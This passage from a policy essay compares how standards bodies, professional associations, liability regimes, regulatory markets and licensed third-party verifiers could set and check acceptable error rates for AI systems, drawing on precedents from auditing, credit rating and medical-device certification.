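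Europe's CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps, but they weight votes by population, and the European Commission often starts the process with a formal request. The first standard written to support the AI Act, EN 18286, covers how companies manage quality. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national bodies voted and commented during the standard's 12-week consultation, and that 17 partner organisations, including Europe's trade union confederation and its network of equality bodies, could comment. Commission officials attend meetings as observers but do not write the text.

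Committees work by consensus, which they can reach without unanimity. ISO's definition requires general agreement, no sustained opposition on important points from any important part of the interests concerned, and a real attempt to reconcile conflicting views. In an example from Mueller and Yoo, civil society groups make up 15 per cent of a committee and most of them object to a proposal. The chair could still declare consensus if nearly all the other members support the proposal and have honestly tried to meet the objections. Mueller and Yoo would prevent this by requiring consensus within each group of participants. Claimants' representatives could then block a limit on wrongful flags that the vendors favoured, and vendors could block the claimants' preferred limit if it cost too much.

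### How a voluntary document becomes binding

The boiler code became binding by incorporation, in which a law or regulation names a private standard and requires people to follow it. Since 1995, Congress has told federal agencies to use private consensus standards where they can, and agencies have incorporated thousands. They normally name a particular edition, so a committee can revise its standard while the law still requires the old one. This gives up some of the speed that Mueller and Yoo value, but it also protects the public if a committee quietly weakens its standard.

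Contracts could also push vendors to meet standards. A welfare agency could refuse to buy software from any vendor without a certificate, and if enough buyers did the same, vendors would have little choice but to get certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for general-purpose AI as it has in industries where a few large customers can dictate terms to suppliers. A handful of developers supply the same models to companies in every sector.

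The EU has a third method. A European standard written at the Commission's request becomes a harmonised standard, and once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the product breaks the law. A company may prove compliance in some other way, but it then has to convince assessors that its method is adequate. An annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act, and independent consultants check the mapping (Bisconti and Galisai, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026).

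According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, the two bodies adopted EN 18286 in July 2026 and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. The remaining standards are late. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request to the Commission about the bodies that write them.

### What the AI standards contain

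The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. One of the 38 controls in its annex, A.6.2.4, requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and what criteria it will use. The organisation can leave out controls if it justifies the omission. An auditor certifies the management system, and the certificate gives no error rate for any product. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

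Other documents from the same ISO/IEC committee deal with testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, describes ways to measure the errors of software that sorts things into classes, as the fraud detector does. A vendor that used its separate measures for wrongful flags and missed frauds would reveal errors that a single figure of 98 per cent accuracy can conceal. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, covers mathematical proofs of robustness. An engineer chooses a range of small changes to an input, such as darkening a photograph by up to 10 per cent, and tries to prove that the system's answer stays the same throughout that range. Neither document sets a limit on errors or a minimum width for the range.

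EN 18286 goes further in one respect, because it supports a law. Clause 8.4.1 of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on, requires a company to write test plans with "methods and numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The company sets the limits, so a vendor that accepted one wrongful flag per 100 honest claims could satisfy this clause as easily as one that accepted one per 10,000. However, the draft also requires a risk management system that an authority could examine.

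| Document | What it requires or describes | Who sets the acceptable error |
|---|---|---|
| ASME boiler code, 1914 | A pressure limit for each boiler, and a test | The committee, through the factor of 5 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process for managing AI | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Ways to measure classification errors | Whoever uses the measurements |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Ways to prove that answers stay stable | Whoever chooses the range to test |
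| EN 18286 (2025 draft) | A quality system, with tests against written limits | The company that supplies the system |

In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as Bisconti and Galisai explain. Under the draft of EN 18286, the company "shall" define its test limits, but only "should consider" consulting people whose rights the system might affect. An annex suggests asking them what level of risk they would accept. A vendor could therefore set the limit on wrongful flags without speaking to any claimants and still comply.

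The draft's legal effect is also narrow. Its annex links it to the AI Act's articles on quality management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, but not to Article 15, which contains the accuracy requirement. For accuracy testing, the draft refers companies to a separate European document, prEN 18229-2.

Process rules still have some value. A vendor that has to write down its limit before testing can't pick a flattering one after seeing the results. A written limit would also give someone who sues a developer, as Mark Walters did, a standard to point to.

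Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards should not set error rates, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the tests and sector standards to add the numbers. A clinical standard might require software to detect a minimum share of ill patients, while a railway standard would use the same family of tests with different limits. Bisconti and Galisai would also require companies to report confidence intervals, so that buyers could see how uncertain the results of a small test are, such as one on a few seasonal workers.

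This structure seems right, and the boiler code fits it, since the code could set a safety factor of 5 only because it covered one kind of product that failed in a well-understood way. But a sector committee would have no better claim than a general one to decide how many honest people a welfare agency may wrongly flag.

### Leaving the details to someone else

Roberts and Ziosi reach a narrower conclusion than Mueller and Yoo. They interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, using fairness in large language models as a case study. Most thought international standards could help, but interviewees also described low adoption, uneven participation, difficulty with questions of value, and procedures too slow for the technology. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop.

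The trouble with values was partly legal. American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process looks suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. One interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. An ISO/IEC report on bias largely avoids such conflicts by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not addressing fairness directly.

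Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should write higher-level standards on process and management for problems that experts already understand. They would leave detailed specifications, such as how to test the newest models, to faster organisations such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and the government AI safety institutes. A manufacturer can build a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and strength, but an equivalent standard for an advanced model would be out of date before the committee voted on it.

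They chose fairness because it is complex, and do not claim it represents every subject. That choice may make standards bodies look worse than they are, since people who disagree about fairness can often agree on whether software has misread a form. Their interviews also record insiders' opinions, and some insiders have a stake in the answer. Still, the contents of ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are what one would expect from their account.

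Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Roberts and Ziosi use "standards" for the products of formal bodies such as ISO, whereas Mueller and Yoo also count those of consortia, including MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers. When Roberts and Ziosi hand the detailed work to MLCommons, Mueller and Yoo would call that private standards-based governance. Mueller and Yoo are themselves unhappy with ISO, because independent experts and civil society groups can join its work only through national bodies.

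It is still disputed whether a formal body can write a detailed AI test that lasts, and whether companies will adopt it without being required to. The European work on accuracy will provide evidence on the first question. Roberts and Ziosi will have underestimated formal bodies if that work produces a test precise enough for two laboratories to get similar results on the same system, and if companies still use the test after a few generations of models. They will have been right if companies instead meet the standard with paperwork and rely on consortium benchmarks for the actual testing.

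Adoption is harder to judge because, as Roberts and Ziosi note, no public dataset records which companies follow which standards. Researchers could compare the uptake of EN 18286, which now has legal backing in Europe, with that of the voluntary ISO/IEC 42001. If many companies outside the EU's reach adopted detailed reliability tests, Mueller and Yoo's confidence in voluntary standards would look justified. So far, their interviewees' experience suggests otherwise, with adoption generally low and several leading developers, including OpenAI, largely absent from the formal committees.

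## The case for professional associations

Professional associations set rules for the people who use tools, and their supporters think that whether an AI system is reliable enough depends largely on how those people use it. A doctor who ignores her profession's rules can lose the right to practise, while a company can ignore a voluntary standard and keep selling its product.

An association of lawyers has a good claim to decide how much checking AI output needs for each legal task, because the lawyer using the software knows what the task is and her colleagues have handled similar ones. Suppose a law firm buys software that gets 1 in 100 contract summaries wrong. A lawyer who wants a rough picture of 500 leases before a meeting can tolerate about five bad summaries. If she is advising a tenant on whether any of the leases lets the landlord cancel, one bad summary could be a disaster. The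 vendor does not know which task she is doing, and a standards committee cannot write a separate limit for every task. An association can also act without a legislature. The American Bar Association (ABA) issued its main ethics guidance on generative AI 20 months after ChatGPT appeared.

A profession's code of conduct sets general duties such as competence and confidentiality, while its practice guidelines cover particular problems, such as which patients to screen and how often. An association can expel members who break its rules, but expulsion hurts only those who need the membership. A licence has more force because it is illegal to do the work without one. In the United States a state board or court normally grants and revokes licences, but it often relies on an association's rules and exams.

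Courts give a profession's customs extra weight, and a doctor who followed them usually wins a malpractice case (*Helling v. Carey* is a rare exception). A profession can therefore change the law by changing its habits. If most radiologists began testing AI software on their own hospital's patients before trusting it, a radiologist who skipped the test could lose a lawsuit even if no law required it.

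### Auditors before and after Enron

Accountants have been writing verification requirements for longer than almost any other profession, because audits are meant to check whether a company's figures are reliable.

In December 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had followed normal practice, which did not require them to look at the stock. Within a year the accountants' institute, now the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), told auditors to watch companies count their stock and to ask customers directly what they owed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also investigated, and in 1940 decided to leave audit procedures to the profession. Auditors still carry out both checks. On the same principle, an auditor of the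 welfare agency's software would choose the test claims herself instead of accepting a file from the vendor.

The profession did much worse at policing its members. In 1977, after critical hearings in Congress, the AICPA set up a system in which audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years, and a Public Oversight Board supervised the reviews. CNN (2002) reported that Arthur Andersen passed a review by Deloitte in August 2001. Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt that December after overstating its profits for years. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work.

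GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a review by Congress's investigators, explains why the AICPA could not discipline anyone quickly. Its ethics division had no power to demand records or testimony, and it could not keep its own files out of lawsuits. It therefore waited for any litigation to end, generally two to three years, before opening a case, and then took 18 months on average. An auditor could go about four years without a penalty. The AICPA's heaviest penalty was expulsion, because only state boards could revoke a licence, and some of them had too little money to investigate properly. The AICPA had also written its quality-control standards so broadly that firms with weak practices could pass a review. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that the reviewers treat the Public Oversight Board as their main client instead of the firm under review, but the AICPA refused.

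Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) under the SEC's supervision. The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), a report on the bill behind the act, argued that by making companies buy audits, securities law had given accountants a valuable franchise, conditional on their serving the public. Under the act, a firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company, and must agree in advance to hand over documents and testimony. The board, on which accountants hold two of the five seats, can write audit standards, inspect firms and bar them.

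The act allowed the board to adopt standards that a professional group had proposed. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* recounts that the AICPA argued for keeping its old role, but the board decided to write the standards itself because it did not want to seem to cede authority to the people it regulated. Still, in April 2003 it adopted all the AICPA's existing audit standards as a stopgap, and it chose a former head of standard-setting at the AICPA as its chief auditor. Enron had damaged the profession's reputation for discipline far more than for technical drafting.

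The AICPA kept the right to set standards for audits of private companies, and state boards kept their power over licences. A public board and a professional association were then in charge of separate copies of the same text, and the association updated its copy faster. In 2024, SEC chair Gary Gensler said in the SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules* that 42 of the 49 stopgap standards still applied to listed companies when he arrived in 2021. The AICPA had updated many of its own by then.

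The public board has done better at inspection, though its results are hard to interpret. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the 2025 figure, because the earlier trend pointed to about 17 per cent and the board has not explained the improvement. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so these rates don't represent audits in general.

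Moving a power from a profession to a public board does not permanently exclude the profession. The PCAOB published the 2025 results after a change of leadership. The SEC had removed four of the board's five members and cut the board's budget, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four firms, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*. Disciplinary actions had already fallen from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties had halved (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026)).

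### Licensing software engineers

The test of professional regulation closest to AI came in June 1998, when Texas tried to make software engineering a licensed profession. The state's engineering board said it wanted to assure public safety. It asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society for computer scientists, to help with an exam, but ACM's council voted in May 1999 not to support licensing.

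*Not Now, Not Like This* gives the council's reasons. The main one was that no exam could show that a person would write safe programs. Structural engineers can sign off a building because they agree on what makes a building sound, but, in the column's words, "We do not have building codes for programs." The Texas scheme also covered only consultants, not employees of companies that made safety-critical software. ACM (2002) added that the public would take a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, and that candidates would have to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint committee with IEEE's Computer Society because it thought the committee had become a campaign for licensing.

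Some members of ACM's advisory panel disagreed, hoping that licensing would make the field mature. Their view has some merit, since American states licensed doctors when many medical treatments were useless or harmful. ACM feared that a premature licence would persuade people that the problem was solved.

Two professors at Rice University had opposed licensing software engineers. Four years later, they wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had had "practically no effect". No student had asked them about it. They pointed out that civil engineers often sell their services directly to governments and the public, who need help telling good engineers from bad ones, while companies write most software and can judge programmers for themselves. That argument works for the company hiring the programmer, but a person claiming benefits has no say in whom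 the software vendor hires.

*NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), from NSPE, the American society for licensed engineers, describes how engineering societies continued to promote licensing. They joined the Texas board in this effort in 2007 and developed a national exam, offered once a year from 2013. Its first five sittings drew 81 candidates in total. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam and 90 for the architectural engineering exam.

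NCEES, the council of state licensing boards that ran the software engineering exam, reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 it decided to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting. Tim Miller, its director of exams, told the National Society of Professional Engineers that it was hard to get people to take an exam when the state boards were not regulating the work. Doctors sit their exams because practising without a licence is a crime, but a programmer could earn just as much without one. Legislators had little reason to require a licence when the leading computing society was telling them that nobody knew what to test.

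### What lawyers and doctors must check

Associations with real power over their members are now writing guidance on AI. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must protect clients' secrets, check the output as closely as the tool and the task require, and reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts.

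One passage in the ABA's guidance comes close to a verification requirement. A lawyer who uses software to summarise a large set of long contracts need not read all of them if she has already compared the software's summaries with the documents in a smaller set and found them accurate. The ABA did not say how many documents to test. If she checks 30 and finds no mistakes, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 9.5 per cent. In a set of 500 contracts, up to 47 could still have bad summaries. The requirement applies to the lawyer, so a vendor whose product fails her test has broken no rule.

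The ABA also cannot enforce the opinion, because the power to discipline lawyers belongs to state courts and the bodies they supervise. Bar regulators in California, Florida, New York and other states have issued their own guidance, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. Texas Policy Research objects to the ABA's later work, especially the second report of its AI task force, arguing that judges and licensing bodies turn voluntary guidance into binding norms without a vote. That description is fair, as malpractice law shows. But a state's highest court can reject the ABA's reading of lawyers' duties, and in Texas voters elect that court.

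Discipline has not stopped lawyers from citing cases that don't exist. In June 2023, a federal judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers had a duty not to cite fictitious cases long before chatbots existed, and the fine was well known, yet judges around the world have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings.

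In June 2025, delegates of the American Medical Association called for clinical AI tools to come with safety and effectiveness data and with explanations that doctors can understand and act on. They wanted a regulator or medical society, not the developer, to judge whether an explanation is good enough. The association can lobby for these requirements but has no authority over developers, and it did not propose an acceptable error rate.

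Guidance to hospitals has more practical effect. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance advising hospitals to assess AI tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially. The American College of Radiology has gone further by recognising, since 2024, radiology departments that keep a list of their AI software, test it locally before use and track its performance. It also runs a registry where departments can compare their results with other sites. Such a registry could show that a product works badly for a group of patients that any single hospital might see too few of to notice the problem.

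Such checks are far from universal. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that about two-thirds of American hospitals were using predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had tested for bias. The survey predates the Joint Commission's guidance, so repeating it would give some idea of whether professional guidance changes what hospitals do.

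### Developers without a profession

The most obvious objection to relying on professions is that the people who build AI don't belong to one that could stop them from working. ACM's code of ethics asks members to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning, but an engineer expelled from ACM could keep doing the same job.

Defenders of professional associations can reply that professions control the customers. If radiologists refused to use software whose maker would not publish test results, the maker would have to publish them or find another market. This works where practitioners choose their own tools, but the caseworkers who deal with fraud flags usually have no licence and no say in what their agency buys, and the claimants have no association.

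Another reply is to leave developers alone and create a profession of AI auditors. In 2022 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who had surveyed working AI auditors, recommended formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, but the auditor needs no qualification. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced a credential in AI auditing in 2025, though no law requires it. The FRONTIER Act would license firms, not individuals, to verify AI models.

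A licence for AI auditors could avoid the fate of the Texas licence if the law required licensed people to do the audits, much as the securities laws of the 1930s created steady work for accountants. ACM's objection would apply more to people who audit general-purpose models than to people who audit fraud-detection software, because there is still no settled body of knowledge on general-purpose models to examine. For fraud-detection software, an examiner could write a fair test on sampling, error rates and confidence levels.

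The AICPA's record suggests that the new profession could help write its own procedures, but somebody else should hold the power to demand documents and punish bad audits. The auditors would also need a figure to audit against. Accountants already report on claims other than financial accounts under attestation standards, which require objective and measurable criteria. The AICPA proposed revisions to these standards in 2026, and the new sections cover sustainability reports, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert February 2026* (2026). An accountant working under these standards could check a vendor's claim that its software wrongly flags no more than 1 honest claimant in 1,000, but could not tell the agency whether that rate is acceptable.

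## The case for dividing the work among institutions

The institutions with the authority to limit an AI system's error rate are rarely the best at testing it, so many writers on AI law want to divide the work. Their proposals differ over who should make each of the four choices in a reliability standard (the definition of an error, the limit, the test cases and the evidence) and over what a company gains by meeting the standard.

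### Lighter liability for certified systems

Scherer would start with a statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, that states the aims of regulation and creates an independent agency. The agency's board would publish the standards for certification. A developer seeking a certificate would test its system, then give the agency the source code, the results and a description of the test conditions. Agency staff would then run their own tests and could certify the system for only some uses.

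The agency could not ban any system. A developer could sell an uncertified system but would face strict liability, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence. A victim could also collect full damages from any company that had designed, sold or operated the system, and that company could then recover shares from the others. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, but a public fund would pay them if every responsible company had gone bankrupt.

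In the negligence example, a vendor that pays a caseworker to check every flag has taken reasonable care under Judge Hand's formula, but its software still wrongly flags 196 people a year, who lose $117,600 in total. The vendor owes them that money unless it has a certificate, in which case they bear the loss themselves. It would therefore pay up to $117,600 a year to be certified, and the seller of a more harmful system would pay more.

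Courts would settle whether the system that caused the harm was the one the agency had certified. If someone had modified it, the court would determine the point at which it stopped matching the certified version. Companies involved before that point would keep the lighter liability, and later ones would lose it. Developers now update their models so often that this question could come up in most cases.

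Scherer argues that legislatures should make the value judgments, including how much risk the public should bear. But his proposed statute would require only that AI be safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. The board, whose officials he wanted to protect from politics, would have to make the most political of the four choices, whether to allow 1 wrongful flag in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

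His forecasts about agency expertise were partly right. Companies outbid the government for specialists, but AI's dominant methods have changed less than he expected. Developers still build the leading models from neural networks, which were already overtaking other methods when he wrote in 2016. An expert hired then would have had to learn about language models, but not a wholly new field.

Scherer suggested limiting the president's power to dismiss an agency's leaders, but the independence he counted on looks less secure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists *Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's dismissal of a federal trade commissioner, among the decisions that have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. Congress could still create Scherer's board but could no longer rely on such a limit to protect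 its members.

### Buying oversight from a licensed regulator

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving the testing to private firms instead. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy the services they describe. They identify two failures in current regulation. The "technical deficit" is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Governments have responded by relying on standards bodies, which creates a "democratic deficit" because voters cannot hold these private committees to account for the political choices they make. To read ISO's 14 AI standards in 2022, Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 and agree not to share them.

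They do not think every technical standard has a democratic deficit. They think engineers could safely regulate steamboat boilers alone, for example, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But the boiler code's safety factor of 5 was also a choice about how much safety to pay for, so the deficit affects more standards than they suggest.

Applied to the welfare software, their scheme would work like this:

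1. The government states the outcome it wants, as a number or a principle. Here it might be no more than one wrongful flag per 1,000 honest claims.
2. Private regulators, either companies or non-profits, apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every vendor must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator decides how its clients will reach the outcome. It might write rules, sample their decisions automatically or build software that detects trouble, and the government can authorise it to impose fines.
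5. The government checks the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since all of them must achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investors and engineers who would never join a government department. They say that developing new regulatory technology is "just not what the public sector is good at". NIST's face-recognition tests and the British institute's Inspect software are evidence against this claim.

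Foreign sales would be simpler too. One regulator might audit a face-recognition company's training data, while another might run statistical tests on its results. Each country would decide which methods to accept, and a company could choose a regulator licensed in every country where it wanted to sell.

| Choice | Scherer | Hadfield and Clark |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | The agency, guided by the statute's aims | The government |
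| How much error to allow | The agency in practice | The government |
| Which cases to test | The developer, then agency staff | The private regulator |
| How much evidence is enough | The agency | The private regulator for each product, and the government for each regulator |

The government then has to check the private regulators, which sometimes takes less work than checking the products. If a regulator has 20 vendors as clients, officials could sample 3,000 honest claims from the whole group instead of 3,000 from each vendor. But an average can hide a bad product. Suppose all 20 vendors handle the same number of claims, and 19 of them wrongly flag 0.5 claimants per 1,000 while the twentieth flags 10. The group's rate is then 0.98 per 1,000, and the regulator keeps its licence.

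Catastrophic risks are much harder to check this way, because the government cannot sample outcomes that have never happened. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. They propose that an expert group license testing firms that can give "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to this misuse, and that the group define "high confidence." The government would then need some of the scarce experts whose absence is the reason for the scheme. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments must build this expertise, and they offer regulatory markets as an addition to other methods.

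### Licensed verifiers in the bills of 2026

Most American proposals now include some version of step 2. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an inventory published in September, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and companies' own plans. It calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, and a licence does not remove that difficulty.

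The original version of California's SB 813 offered AI companies some protection from liability if they chose to be certified by a private body, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its consumer attorneys opposed that version.

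Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No company has to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, which is roughly the weight courts already give to industry standards.

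A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An early version would have let the public report an auditor's misconduct to the state, according to LegiPlex's summary.

Of the three state laws on the most advanced models, only Illinois's requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

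The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, would create two levels of checking. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety plan. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and its safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

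The U.S. House of Representatives text would also require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete or if models it approved turn out to carry unacceptable risk. In the second case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. Congress's investigators would report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

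The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal clearinghouse to make auditors more independent of the companies they audit. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

| Proposal | Who licenses the checker | Who pays | Who writes the test | What a pass gives the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
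| Regulatory markets | Government | The company, which chooses its regulator | The private regulator | Compliance with the duty to have a regulator |
| California's SB 813 | A state agency | The company, at market rates | The verifier, within state criteria | Evidence to use in a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | The company, which chooses its verifier | The verifier, with Commerce's approval | No liability shield in the verification rules |
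| Clearinghouse | A federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees | Accredited auditors, within minimum standards | No liability shield among the main recommendations |

None of these proposals sets an error rate. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set one, but the bills that resemble their scheme mostly leave this to verifiers and officials, which restores much of the democratic deficit the scheme was meant to remove.

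The plans also differ on what happens after a model fails. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them. The June draft of the federal bill let attorneys general ask a court for an order, Anthropic's plan would let the government block or deter a release, and OpenAI's would give it little more than an advisory role.

A lack of money could limit all of these institutions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The investigation used $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI paid for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). A verifier that cannot cover such costs itself has to depend on the industry it checks.

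### When the customer pays for the verdict

Credit rating agencies held a similar position before the financial crisis of 2008. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission relied on the ratings of agencies it recognised in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. Bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

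Payment was not the only cause. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, and many investors who had no fees at stake made the same mistake. Earlier ratings provide a cleaner test of the effect of payment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared their ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also charged issuers, when the gap disappeared. Its ratings rose mainly on bonds that promised higher fees.

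Competition did not help either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose and predicted defaults less accurately. This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark's proposal, which relies on competition to improve private regulators.

They can reply that the government never checked the rating agencies' results. The SEC had no direct power to supervise the agencies until Congress passed a law in 2006, and no agency expected to lose its recognition for bad predictions. That difference matters, but results also arrive late. Rating agencies had decades of data on ordinary company bonds and very little on the newest mortgage products, and AI verifiers will have the same problem with each new generation of models.

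Europe's experience with breast implants shows a different weakness. EU law required implant makers to get a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private organisation approved by a national government. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany, whose inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. The company was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and its founder later admitted that staff had hidden the evidence before each visit. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined the purchase records. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that many implants had ruptured. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women had received the company's implants.

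TÜV also depended on its client for fees, but its narrow checks probably did more damage. It had certified the company's design documents and quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. An honest inspector could have followed those rules and missed the fraud. By contrast, FDA inspectors visited the company's plant in 2000 because it wanted to sell saline implants in America, and they found serious manufacturing failures.

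The same gap could appear in AI, where an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management and not its products. Fathom argues that licensed verifiers must use their own tools to examine the models themselves, which would be closer to crash-testing a car. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers access to a developer's systems, but how much testing they do depends largely on the verifiers' own plans and Commerce's approval of them.

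### Changing who chooses and who pays

The best evidence for a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors under this system reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit on particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

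The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from it how much random assignment achieved alone. The repeat measurements also depended on smoke having a true reading that a second engineer could find. A government could check audits of fraud-detection software in the same way, by giving a second auditor a fresh sample of verified claims. But two honest teams testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities might disagree even if both were right about what they saw.

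The clearinghouse would use both random or otherwise neutral assignment and pooled fees. But companies opt in, so a developer that expects a bad report can stay out unless a law or a large customer requires it to join. California's law and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit use a milder safeguard, a ban on payment that depends on the result. Rating agencies often earned their full fee only if the issuer used their rating. The ban would have stopped that, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring someone friendlier the next year.

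Politics may be the larger obstacle. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a public board assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the problem, and the SEC reported in 2012 but never adopted an assignment system. If legislators would not impose random assignment two years after a financial crisis, they may be slow to impose it on AI developers.

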